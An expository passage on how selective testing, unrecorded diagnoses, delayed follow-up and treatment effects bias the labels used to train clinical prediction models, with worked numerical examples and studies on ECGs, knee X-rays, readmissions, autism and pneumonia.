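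Balachandar and colleagues found an error of this kind in real data. They used UK Biobank records of 54,746 women who were 45 or under at the start of a ten-year period. Over the ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. The UK routinely invites women for screening only from the age of 50, so a woman who was 43 at the start could expect an invitation within the ten years. A woman who was 36 would usually have a mammogram only for a particular reason, such as a lump or a mother with the disease, neither of which was among the model's seven features.

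A model trained only on the tested women learned that the risk of breast cancer rises with age and then falls sharply, which contradicts the epidemiological evidence. More flexible models of two kinds also learned an implausible age trend. A model that counted untested women as cancer-free did not, so excluding these women distorted the age trend more than mislabelling them did.

### How a normal tracing comes to look dangerous

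Schubert and colleagues explain how a tested-only model can reverse the order of patients' risks. Their example is acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks. The only input to their models is the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of the syndrome change the ECG in characteristic ways, but others can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors can see a blockage through cardiac catheterisation, in which they pass an instrument into the heart's arteries and inject a dye that shows up on X-rays. Because the procedure is invasive, they reserve it for patients whose ECG, symptoms or blood tests worry them.

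Let U = 1 if a patient has disease that the ECG cannot show, and let π be the share of patients with such hidden disease, which is the same whatever the tracing looks like. Among patients with tracing x, doctors test a share a(x) of those with hidden disease and a share b(x) of those without it. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of hidden disease among the tested patients:

P(U = 1 | x, T = 1) / P(U = 0 | x, T = 1) = π / (1 − π) × a(x) / b(x)

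For the untested patients, the last fraction becomes (1 − a(x)) / (1 − b(x)).

Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal tracing and 50 of them (5%) have hidden disease. Because of their symptoms, doctors test 90% of these 50, but only 10% of the other 950. The tested patients then include 45 with hidden disease and 95 without, so about 32% have it. The untested patients include 5 with hidden disease and 855 without, so about 0.6% have it. In the formula, multiplying the original odds of 5 to 95 by 90/10 gives the odds among tested patients, 45 to 95.

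Another 1,000 patients have an alarming tracing. Of these, 200 have disease that the ECG shows, and 50 have hidden disease, the same 5% as before. Doctors test 90% of the 1,000, because the tracing alone is reason enough to test.

| | Normal tracing | Alarming tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Tested patients who are ill | 45 of 140 (32%) | 225 of 900 (25%) |
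| Untested patients who are ill | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

A model trained only on tested patients assigns a higher risk to a normal tracing (32%) than to an alarming one (25%). More data from tested patients would not help, because these are the correct risks in that group. Selection for testing has made hidden disease 27 percentage points more common among tested patients with the normal tracing than among those with the alarming one, which outweighs the 20-point difference in visible disease in the other direction. If 30% of patients with the alarming tracing had visible disease, the model would rank the two tracings correctly despite this selection.

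Schubert and colleagues simulated this mechanism with known probabilities. The visible signal raised the risk of detectable disease from 5% to 35%. A separate clinical sign, which the doctors saw and the model did not, was present in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the others. The researchers gradually moved from random testing to testing based on the signal and the sign. When hidden disease made up 70% of all cases, the AUC of the model trained only on tested patients eventually fell to 0.38 among untested patients, so patients with the disease usually got lower scores than patients without it. With fully targeted testing, the AUC fell below 0.5 once hidden disease made up about 35% to 40% of cases. Neither selective testing nor hidden disease alone reversed the ranking. A model trained only on the detectable disease ranked patients better than chance throughout.

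### Heart disease in patients without catheterisation

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in real patients. One dataset, from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital, included 2,437 visits followed by catheterisation within ten days and 65,854 visits followed by neither catheterisation nor a stress test, which checks for signs of a blockage while the heart is working hard. The researchers took three large neural networks already trained on ECGs and trained them further on the catheterised patients. The label was whether doctors opened or bypassed a blocked artery within ten days.

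Among catheterised patients, the three models predicted these procedures with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The untested patients have no such label, so the researchers used major adverse cardiovascular events in the next 30 days, which can include heart damage, dangerous heart rhythms and death. The AUCs were only 0.381 to 0.478 for these events and 0.387 to 0.442 for death alone.

A second dataset, from a hospital in Chongqing, China, contained ECGs from 18,909 patients, all of whom had catheterisation, and recorded which form of the syndrome each one had. To vary the label, the researchers trained a separate model for each form and applied each model to the untested patients in the first dataset.

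| Form of disease used as the label | AUC for that form in Chongqing | AUC for 30-day events in untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, a heart attack from a fully or almost fully blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG change (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that change (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina, reduced blood flow without detectable death of heart muscle | 0.618 | 0.310 |
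| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.517 |

Events followed 2.7% of ECGs from untested patients in the lowest tenth of occlusion scores and 30.5% in the highest tenth. For unstable angina scores, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth to 5.7% in the highest. The model for the whole syndrome seems to have learned both patterns, since events were most common among patients with very low or very high scores. A broad label that covers every form of the disease may therefore produce a less useful model than a narrower label for a condition that the ECG can show.

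Schubert and colleagues attribute the unstable angina result to selective testing, but the way the labels divide patients could also have contributed. In the Chongqing training data, every patient with the syndrome is labelled with exactly one of STEMI, NSTEMI or unstable angina. Heart attack patients therefore make up more than a fifth of the negative examples for a model of unstable angina. The model can learn to treat signs of a heart attack as evidence against unstable angina, and would then give low scores to people in great danger even if doctors had tested everybody. The same model also did worse than chance at predicting 30-day events among catheterised patients, with an AUC of 0.402, so part of the reversal was already present before anyone applied the model to untested patients. This explanation does not account for the results of the three models trained to predict procedures.

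The 30-day events are also an imperfect proxy for missed disease, as the researchers acknowledge. Some people with a missed blockage have no event within a month, and some events have nothing to do with a blockage. The second problem looks large, because events followed 8,362 of the untested visits, whereas doctors opened or bypassed an artery after only 796 visits. If most of the events came from missed disease, doctors would have missed many times more cases than they treated. More likely, many of these patients had other serious illnesses, or heart disease that doctors knew about but did not want to treat invasively.

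Frail patients could also produce low AUCs. If people with very abnormal tracings are often too ill for a procedure, a model trained on procedures may learn to give such tracings low scores, even though these people are the most likely to die. The models would still be unsafe for choosing whom to test, but hidden disease would be only part of the reason.

### Why weighting on the model's inputs failed

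A common remedy for selection is to weight the training patients so that together they resemble the target group. Schubert and colleagues tried this in their simulation, giving each tested patient the weight (1 − e) / e, where e is the patient's probability of being tested. Patients who resemble the untested therefore count for more. When the researchers estimated e from the model's input alone, the AUC among untested patients was 0.378, the same as without weights. When they used the true testing probabilities, which also depended on the hidden clinical sign, the AUC rose to 0.638.

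Doctors tested 140 of the 1,000 patients with a normal tracing, so a researcher who knows only the tracing estimates a 14% probability of testing for each of them and gives each tested patient a weight of 86/14, or about 6.1. The 45 sick patients and the 95 healthy ones all get this same weight, so 32% of the weighted total is still sick. Weights based on X cannot change the risk that the model learns for a given tracing, although they can change how much one tracing counts relative to another.

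If the researcher uses the true probabilities of testing, each sick patient, who had a 90% chance of being tested, gets a weight of 1/9, and each healthy patient, who had a 10% chance, gets a weight of 9. The 45 sick patients then count as 5 and the 95 healthy ones as 855, which are the actual numbers among the untested. But to calculate these weights, the researcher would have to know what the doctors had noticed. Balachandar and colleagues also tried weighting based on recorded features in the breast cancer data, and the false age trend remained.

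In the simulation, training only on detectable disease gave the same AUC as the true weights, 0.638, without using information about the testing decisions. The model's predicted probabilities were less accurate because the training left out the hidden cases. This approach also requires labels that distinguish the forms of disease, which the Chongqing data had. Another option is to add the missing information, such as symptoms and blood results, to the model's inputs so that less of the disease is hidden.

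### Heart attacks that doctors did not test for

When a model predicts a high risk for a patient the doctor did not test, the doctor may have overlooked the danger or may have had a good reason not to test that nobody recorded. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in testing for blockages in the heart's arteries. They studied 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients at a leading US hospital from 2010 to 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation after 2.9% of the visits. The researchers counted a test as positive if doctors then put in a stent, a tube that holds the artery open, or did bypass surgery. By this measure, 14.6% of the tested patients were positive.

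Their model predicted the test result from 16,405 variables available when the patient arrived. To find overtesting, they needed outcomes only for tested patients. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% of tests were positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. On average, testing cost $89,714 per year of life saved, which is usually considered acceptable. But for the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, it cost about $1.35 million.

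Undertesting was harder to establish. Among patients whose predicted risk would have put them in the top fifth of tested patients, doctors tested only 38.3%. If the model was right about the high-risk patients they left out, testing them would have found 2,738 blockages in the evaluation data, where doctors had found 266. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered the larger number implausible and looked for information that the model lacked. ECGs were available for some patients, and doctors could see them when deciding whom to test. Adding the ECGs to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, including all the untested ones at highest risk.

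The researchers therefore used the model's predictions only to pick out groups of untested patients, and looked for evidence of mistakes in how many of those patients had an adverse cardiac event within 30 days. Under clinical decision rules, doctors should consider a test if this risk is above 2%. The average among eligible untested patients was 1.1%, but it was 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk and 6.8% in the next group. These two groups made up 0.9% of the untested patients.

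Some doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in these patients at all. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk and found that adverse events followed 4.3% of the untested visits without an ECG and 6.6% of those without a blood test for troponin. If the doctors had recognised the danger but thought the patients too frail for treatment, they would normally still have ordered an ECG and a troponin test, because both are cheap and help with other decisions.

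For more direct evidence, the researchers used differences between shifts. Some triage teams send more patients for testing than others, and patients do not choose who is on duty. For each patient, the researchers measured the shift's tendency to test by its testing rate for all the other patients, adjusting for the hour, the day and the time of year. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, race and income, and differed only slightly in predicted risk. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift had no clear effect on health, but among the highest-risk patients it lowered deaths over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

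Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. They estimate that the number of additional patients who should have been tested was between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number tested, depending on assumptions about who benefits. They found both problems again in a national sample of 4.4 million Medicare visits, although those data lacked ECGs and exact arrival times.

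This may be partly because doctors rely on too few signs. The simple risk model that best matched their decisions used 49 variables, whereas the one that best predicted test results used 224. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. A dataset of tested patients will therefore contain too few people whose heart attacks begin with less typical symptoms, which gives a model less chance to learn those symptoms.

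### Can researchers infer that doctors were wrong?

Rambachan (2022) shows in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that researchers cannot prove such mistakes from decisions alone. If doctors' priorities may depend on every characteristic of a patient, or if the outcomes of untested patients could take any value, any pattern of testing is consistent with accurate beliefs. Researchers therefore have to limit both possibilities with assumptions. Mullainathan and Obermeyer do this by treating later events as evidence of missed blockages, and by assuming that doctors would not knowingly leave a patient above the 2% threshold untested unless treatment was unsuitable.

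The adverse events may overstate the number of missed blockages. To make use of the untested patients, the researchers added predictions of adverse events to their model's inputs, so it may have picked out people who were likely to become seriously ill for any reason, although they excluded patients aged 80 or over and those with advanced cancer or dementia. In the highest-risk group, 4.9% had either a dangerous heart rhythm or a diagnosed blockage with a positive troponin test, which is still well above 2%. However, the count leaves out non-fatal events treated at other hospitals, which makes the problem look smaller.

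The comparison between shifts avoids some of these problems, but it assumes that the triage team affects survival only through testing for blockages. A careful nurse might also notice sepsis or call a doctor sooner. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that such care should have helped lower-risk patients too, and they found no such benefit. This reply is only partly convincing, because very sick patients gain most from good care of any sort.

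The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In one of the paper's examples, high-risk patients had a 19.9% chance of being tested on the highest-testing shifts and 16.8% on the lowest. If those 3 extra tests per 100 patients prevented 2.5 deaths, nearly every extra test saved a life. The paper also gives a much larger estimate of the difference between shifts, 32.3% against 5.8%, which would mean about one death prevented for every ten extra tests. That is still a high rate for a test that often finds nothing. The true benefit is probably smaller than the estimate, or the shifts differed in other ways.

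Studies of other tests have similar problems. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* also finds that doctors fail to direct scans for blood clots in the lungs to the patients at greatest risk. It infers each doctor's threshold for testing from the results of patients the doctor was almost indifferent about testing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer criticise this approach for assuming that a statistical model can recover the risk the doctor perceived. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2025), in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, add that doctors differ in diagnostic skill, beliefs, incentives and the patients they see, and that studies of one factor often need strong assumptions about the others. For example, a doctor with limited diagnostic skill may miss a blockage despite responding sensibly to an unclear picture of the patient's condition.

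Some evidence of poor targeting of tests needs fewer assumptions. Currie and colleagues cite a study by Coussens that compared emergency patients just under and just over 40. Their risk of heart disease should be almost the same, but testing for it rose by almost 10% at 40, and diagnoses rose by 20%. The jump was larger for women and for patients without chest pain. Doctors appear to treat 40 as the age at which heart disease becomes a possibility, so some 39-year-olds probably go home with heart disease that a test would have found.

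## Who is diagnosed, when, and whose diagnosis is recorded

Even when a test shows signs of disease, a diagnosis may never be recorded. Jeong and colleagues followed UK Biobank participants whose blood test results were in the disease range at enrolment but whose records contained no diagnosis or treatment. Most later had the same kind of test at their general practice. Within a year of a first abnormal result there, 81% of people in the diabetic range had a diagnosis or relevant prescription on record, compared with 38% with anaemia and 37% with reduced kidney function.

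Some of these omissions may be sensible, because a doctor can decide that a borderline value needs no diagnosis. Five years after enrolment, doctors had recorded anaemia in only 23% of people whose haemoglobin had been just below the threshold. But they had recorded it in only 54% of people whose haemoglobin had been at least 2 grams per decilitre below it. A label built from diagnosis codes therefore depends on how doctors interpret a result as well as on the result.

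### Knee pain that the X-ray grade leaves out

The label for knee osteoarthritis is often a Kellgren-Lawrence grade from 0 to 4, which a radiologist assigns by judging an X-ray. Researchers developed this scale decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grade does not measure. If the grade does miss damage, a model trained to reproduce it will miss that damage too, and an audit against radiologists' grades will not detect the error.

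In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues tested these explanations by changing the label. They trained a neural network to look at a knee X-ray and predict the pain the patient reported in that knee. The data covered 4,172 people aged 45 to 79 with osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Their answers to questions about pain during activities such as straightening the knee were converted to a score from 0 to 100. The team trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295.

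In the test group, Black patients' pain scores averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers calculated how much of this gap remained after adjusting for the radiologist's grade and, separately, for the network's prediction. They did the same for income and education.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap after adjusting for the grade | Gap after adjusting for the network's prediction |
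|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's prediction accounted for 43% (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%). Some of the extra pain therefore seems to have a cause in the knee that is visible in the image but left out of the grade, although the researchers could not tell which features of the image the network used.

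The choice of label could affect who gets a knee replacement, because patients with higher grades are more likely to have the operation. Pierson's team treated a knee as potentially eligible if it had both severe pain and severe damage. Measuring damage by the network's prediction instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The team did not observe how surgeons decide, or whether these additional patients would benefit from surgery.

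### Is reported pain a better label?

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, point out that the study treats the patient's pain score as the "ground truth" and attributes the gap to the knee without a causal explanation. Pain scores have other causes too. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* lists genes, past experience, expectations, mood and culture among the influences on how people respond to pain. It also cites evidence that heightened nervous system sensitivity is associated with worse symptoms but not with worse X-rays. Its own data, from five racial and ethnic populations, show a strong association between the Kellgren-Lawrence grade and pain, so the grade does reflect something that matters to patients.

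These objections would be more serious if the pain score were the measure of damage, but the network's only input is the X-ray. It makes the same prediction for two patients with identical X-rays, even if one reports more pain because of stress. Causes outside the knee can distort its predictions only if they correlate with something visible in the image. This could happen if the network detected patients' race from their X-rays and learned to predict more pain for Black patients. The gap would then appear to come from the knee even if it did not.

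Pierson's team found that the predictions were also related to pain within racial and income groups, so the network had learned more than group membership. In a stronger test, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. Its predictions still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large samples that included Black patients accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade, on average. The researchers credit the diversity of the training data for this improvement, but a learned association between race and pain could explain part of it.

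Reported pain is probably the better label for deciding who might get relief from an operation, since the operation is meant to treat pain. The grade is closer to what a study of cartilage wear needs to measure. The network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain scores and the grade explained 10%, so neither is a good guide to an individual's pain.

Most developers will use the grade anyway because it is available. According to slides published by the National Academies, every hospital stores X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, but X-rays paired with patients' accounts of their pain are much harder to find. Collecting such accounts can also introduce bias. Cross and colleagues warn that some groups may be less able to report their symptoms, for instance through a smartphone app.

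### Strokes among people who often see a doctor

Whether a heart attack or stroke is recorded depends on whether the patient seeks help in time and a doctor recognises the symptoms. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that women can have different symptoms of acute coronary syndrome from men and receive delayed care as a result, which may skew diagnosis labels by sex. According to *A Machine Learning Approach to Support Urgent Stroke Triage Using Administrative Data*, women, Black and Hispanic people, older people on Medicare and people in rural areas are less likely to get a stroke diagnosis in time for treatment.

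*Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) is the source of the stroke model mentioned earlier, in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. People with these events on record use a lot of health care, so if they have a mild stroke, they are more likely to go to hospital and be diagnosed. The associations with screening and injury could also have a medical explanation, since screening becomes more common with age and a fall can be a sign of frailty, but sinusitis is harder to explain this way.

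Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that algorithms trained on such data can "reproduce and even magnify existing errors". For example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 people screened for colon cancer have a stroke, and doctors record 16 of the strokes. Among 1,000 unscreened people, 25 have a stroke, but doctors record only 12. A model trained on these records would estimate the risk as 1.6% for screened people and 1.2% for unscreened people, although the screened people's actual risk is lower. If the hospital then offers extra examinations to people with high scores, it might find three more of the strokes among screened people. A model retrained on the new records would estimate the risks as 1.9% and 1.2%, so the false difference would grow without any change in people's health.

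Insurance also affects who is diagnosed, because people may use more care when an insurer pays for it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* models diabetes diagnoses in the United States with a threshold that depends on whether a person has health insurance. With suitable thresholds, the model's predictions were close to those of a model trained on true diabetes status, but the diagnoses alone are not enough to determine those thresholds.

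### Patients treated at another hospital

Patients can also get a prompt and correct diagnosis at a hospital whose records the developer does not have. Yan (2025), in *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, calls the share of true outcomes that a dataset captures its observability:

observability = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 1)

Differential observability means that the sensitivity of the records, the share of actual events they capture, varies between groups. For example, a hospital might try to predict which patients will need another hospital stay within 30 days of discharge. A patient who lives two hours away and goes to a local hospital for that stay will look, in the first hospital's records, like someone who stayed well.

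Yan simulated this in two stages. A patient's group (A) and another risk factor (X) determine the chance of the outcome, and the group also determines the chance that the records capture it:

logit P(Y = 1) = β₀ + β₁X + β₂A

logit P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 1) = γ₀ + γ₁A

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, β₂ is the group's effect on the outcome, and γ₁ is its effect on recording. For each combination of values, Yan generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 patients and trained one model with group membership as a feature and one without. Yan measured unfairness as the average gap between true and predicted risk in one group minus the same gap in the other.

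Including group membership in the model reduced this difference when membership affected only the outcome, but increased it when membership affected only how the outcome was recorded. In one simulation, the records captured practically every outcome in one group and about 27% in the other. Without group membership, the model underestimated risk equally in both groups. Adding it made the predictions almost exactly right for the well-recorded group but didn't help the other group, whose predicted risk was still much too low.

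If group membership affects both the outcome and the recording, the sizes of the two effects determine whether including it in a model widens or narrows the gap between the groups' prediction errors. Suppose the true risk of readmission is 30% in group 1 and 20% in group 2, the groups are equally large and otherwise alike, and the records capture 90% of readmissions in group 2. If they capture 80% in group 1, the recorded rates are 24% and 18%. A model that includes group membership then predicts 6 points too low for group 1 and 2 points too low for group 2, a gap of 4 points. A model without it predicts 21% for everyone, which is 9 points too low for group 1 and 1 point too high for group 2, a gap of 10 points. But if the records capture only half of group 1's readmissions, its recorded rate falls to 15%, and the gap is 13 points with group membership and still 10 without it.

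The recorded data do not show which case applies. Yan trained a readmission model on discharges from one hospital in 2018 and 2019, with and without a feature for whether the patient lived in the hospital's county. Including the feature reduced the difference in calibration between local and other patients from 1.8 to 1.0 percentage points, which in an ordinary audit would be a reason to keep it. Yan argues for leaving it out, assuming that living nearby affects where patients are readmitted but not whether they are. That assumption may be wrong, because patients who travel a long way to a large hospital are often more seriously ill.

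### How many readmissions one health system missed

Yan also estimated observability at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, using 5,564 admissions of patients with end-stage kidney disease. These patients qualify at any age for Medicare, the US public insurance programme, whose claims should show readmissions to any hospital. Yan weighted 53,009 admissions from the state's Medicare claims to resemble Duke's and calculated how many readmissions to expect among Duke's patients.

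| Group | Readmission rate in Duke's records | Estimated true rate | Estimated share recorded (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 25.1% | 27.4% | 92% (87–98%) |
| Men | 24.8% | 25.3% | 98% (91–108%) |
| Women | 25.6% | 30.5% | 84% (77–91%) |
| White | 23.6% | 29.5% | 80% (69–92%) |
| Black | 25.8% | 26.8% | 93% (90–104%) |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 26.3% | 57% (31–84%) |

(The two rates for Black patients imply a share of 96%, not the 93% that Yan reports.)

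According to these estimates, Duke's records make men and women look almost equally likely to return to hospital, but women's true rate is about 5 percentage points higher. The records were also more complete for Black patients than for White patients, so a disadvantaged group does not always have the poorer records. The estimated share was 96% for patients who lived locally and 87% for others, but this difference could be due to chance.

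The estimates are uncertain for reasons that the confidence intervals don't cover. In the unweighted claims, women had a slightly lower readmission rate than men (29.7% against 31.3%), so the finding that Duke missed more of women's readmissions than of men's depends on the weighting. The weights rely on both sources coding illnesses the same way, but one category of high blood pressure appeared in 39.2% of Duke's admissions and 0.8% of the claims, which probably reflects differences in coding more than in health. The claims also end in 2018 and Duke's data in 2022, so the method would count any general fall in readmissions after 2018 as missing records. The figure for Hispanic patients comes from only 93 admissions, about 14 of them followed by a recorded readmission.

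### Diagnoses that arrive after the data end

Some diagnoses are missing from a dataset because they have not happened yet. If a study follows children to age five, an autistic child diagnosed at six counts as unaffected. Suppose 4% of children in each of two groups will eventually be diagnosed with autism. By age five, doctors have diagnosed three quarters of these children in group 1 but only 40% in group 2, where families wait longer for an assessment. The data then show autism in 3% of group 1 and 1.6% of group 2.

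Delays of this kind can leave most cases unlabelled. Yan tried to predict, when children were 18 months old, which of them would be diagnosed with a neurodevelopmental condition, such as autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, by age five and a half. Among children born in 2017, six months of follow-up captured 14.3% of these diagnoses and two years captured 46.7%. A developer who wants complete labels has to wait four years, by which time diagnostic practice may have changed.

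Late diagnosis also means that an adult's new diagnosis may record a disease that was already present. Jeong and colleagues found that 48% of people whose first diabetes record came in the year after enrolment already had blood sugar in the diabetic range at enrolment. A model trained to predict such records is partly predicting when a doctor will notice existing diabetes. This can mislead developers who use later diagnoses to choose between models. Of the anaemia models the team compared, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose haemoglobin was already low.

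Contrary to the expected social pattern, doctors recorded anaemia within five years more often in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived (by 11 percentage points), and more often in non-white than in white participants (by 14 points). Differences in haemoglobin level did not explain this. But some of the unrecorded anaemia may have been temporary. Among people who still had no record at a second assessment a few years later, only 26% still had low haemoglobin.

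### Separating whether from when

Statisticians usually handle incomplete follow-up with survival models, which use each person's data up to the point where observation stops and estimate the chance of an event by a given time. In the example above, a survival model would correctly estimate a 3% chance of diagnosis by the age of five in group 1 and 1.6% in group 2, but these estimates would mislead a doctor who wants to know which children will ever need a diagnosis. Standard survival models also assume that everyone would eventually have the event, which is true of death but not of autism.

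Wu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Using mixture cure models to address algorithmic bias in diagnostic timing*, propose a model that cancer researchers developed for patients who are cured and will never relapse. It divides the population into people who will eventually have the event and people who never will:

S_pop(t | x, z) = 1 − π(z) + π(z) S(t | x)

Here S_pop is the share of all children without a diagnosis at age t, π is the share who will ever get one, and S is the share of those future cases not yet diagnosed at age t. The features that influence when a child is diagnosed are x, and those that influence whether the child is ever diagnosed are z. The same feature can appear in both. For group 2, π is 4% and S at age five is 60%, so S_pop is 96% + 4% × 60% = 98.4%, which leaves the 1.6% with a diagnosis. For group 1, S at age five is 25% and S_pop is 97%. The developer uses π as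 the prediction, and it is 4% in both groups.

Estimating π is difficult before all the diagnoses have been made. A rate of 1.6% at age five fits a π of 4% with 40% of cases diagnosed so far, but also a π of 2% with 80% diagnosed. The model distinguishes between these by the shape of the curve, since new diagnoses should be tapering off if most have already happened. This works only if the assumed distribution of waiting times is roughly right. Wu and colleagues assumed a log-normal distribution, in which most diagnoses come fairly early and a few come very late.

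They first simulated datasets of 10,000 people in two groups, with 25% of each group eventually diagnosed. The median age at diagnosis was 4 in one group and between 4 and 10 in the other. Logistic regression and two standard survival models predicted lower probabilities for the late-diagnosed group, especially when the data ended early. The mixture cure model's estimates stayed close to 25% in both groups but varied more between datasets. The test favoured this model because the researchers had generated the waiting times from the log-normal distribution it assumes. With an eventual rate of 2.5%, closer to that of autism, the mixture cure model's benefit was smaller, and random variation was large compared with the difference between groups.

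The team then used insurance claims for 50,035 children born in 2014 and enrolled in North Carolina's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes. A child counted as autistic after two autism diagnoses in the claims. The researchers cut the data off at different ages, fitted the four models with race or ethnicity (White, Black or Hispanic) as the only feature, and compared the predictions with each group's rate of diagnosis by age nine.

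All four models predicted too few diagnoses when the data ended early. The mixture cure model came closest, and its advantage was greatest for Black children. Its predictions were very uncertain with a cut-off at three years and close to the final rates with a cut-off at six. A developer could therefore use data from children about three years younger than otherwise necessary. But the median age at autism diagnosis in the United States is about four, so many children have already been diagnosed by six.

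The mixture cure model corrects for late diagnoses, but not for diagnoses that are never made. White children in the North Carolina data had the highest rate of autism diagnosis at age nine, and Wu and colleagues treated each group's observed rate as correct. They also cite recent monitoring at 11 US sites, which found more autism diagnoses among Black and Hispanic children than among White children. They note that Medicaid data do not represent the whole country, which may explain the difference. But if doctors in North Carolina overlook autism more often in Black and Hispanic children, the model will count the overlooked children among those who would never be diagnosed, and its predictions for these groups will be too low however long the follow-up lasts.

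## Outcomes changed or defined by treatment

Treatment affects labels in two ways. Some developers use a treatment decision as the label, such as surgery, admission or a course of antibiotics, so their models predict whom doctors treat. Others use a health event, such as a death or a stroke, which treatment may have prevented or hastened. Even if these events are recorded correctly for every patient, a model trained on them can give doctors a misleading risk estimate for deciding whom to treat.

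### Treatment as the label

Hospitals use deterioration models to warn staff that a patient on an ordinary ward is getting worse. No test defines deterioration, so developers pick events that tend to follow it. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* examined 12 algorithms in use. Eleven counted death in hospital as deterioration, and nine counted an unplanned transfer to intensive care. But a transfer happens only if a doctor requests it and the unit has a bed.

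Suppose 100 of 1,000 ward patients deteriorate in each of two hospitals. One has spare intensive care beds, and its doctors transfer 80 of the 100, along with 30 patients who would have been fine on the ward. The other is nearly full, and its doctors transfer 50 of the 100 and 5 others. The transfer rates are 11% and 5.5%, so a model trained to predict transfer that can tell the hospitals apart will give patients in the full hospital half the predicted risk. Including deaths in the label catches some of the deteriorating patients whom doctors did not transfer, but those who recovered on the ward are still labeled as not having deteriorated.

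Labels based on treatment produce false positives when a patient is transferred or operated on unnecessarily, and false negatives when a patient who needs surgery refuses it. Sepsis definitions that require several days of antibiotics have the same problem, as do the artery procedures used as labels for the ECG models.

Such models may also perform worse at other hospitals, because hospitals differ in how they treat patients and how they document that treatment. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* describes a study by Clive and colleagues that used health records to identify when doctors had withdrawn life support. The study's models performed worse at other sites, which the review links to local documentation habits.

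### Events that treatment prevents

Suppose that two groups of patients would each have a 40% risk of a serious complication without treatment, and that treatment halves the risk. Doctors treat 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. If r is the untreated risk, c the share of patients who get treatment and e the proportion by which treatment cuts the risk, then

risk in the records = r × (1 − c × e)

This gives 24% for group 1 and 32% for group 2, although the groups started out equally sick.

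Undertreatment therefore makes a group look riskier, and undertesting makes it look safer. The same group may well experience both, since people who struggle to see a doctor miss tests and treatment.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 40% | 40% |
| Share of patients who get treatment | 80% | 40% |
| Recorded risk if doctors record every complication | 24% | 32% |
| Recorded risk if doctors miss a quarter of group 2's complications | 24% | 24% |
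| Recorded risk if doctors miss half of group 2's complications | 24% | 16% |

The two errors cancel in the fourth row. An auditor would see the same risk in both groups, although group 2 has a third more complications and gets half as much treatment. Correcting only for the missed complications would bring group 2 back to 32%, and a developer might then conclude that its members are sicker by nature.

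Whether the 32% harms group 2 depends on how the hospital uses it. If patients with high scores get extra treatment, more care goes to people who previously had too little. If the hospital reserves a scarce treatment for patients who are likely to do well, patients in group 2 are less likely to get it because their group was undertreated in the past.

A related error arises when treatment works better for some patients than for others. Suppose two kinds of patient both have an untreated risk of 40%, and doctors treat all of them. Treatment lowers the risk to 10% for the first kind and 30% for the second. A model trained on the results will rate the first kind as much safer, but those patients would lose the most if a low score led a doctor to withhold treatment. *Ground(less) Truth* calls this "intervention effects" and cites work by Coston and colleagues showing that ordinary prediction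 underestimates risk for the high-risk people who would respond best to intervention.

### Asthma and deaths from pneumonia

The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that a program for learning simple rules produced the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death.

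Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and that care worked well. If doctors had used the prediction to send these patients home, the patients would have lost the care that made their risk low.

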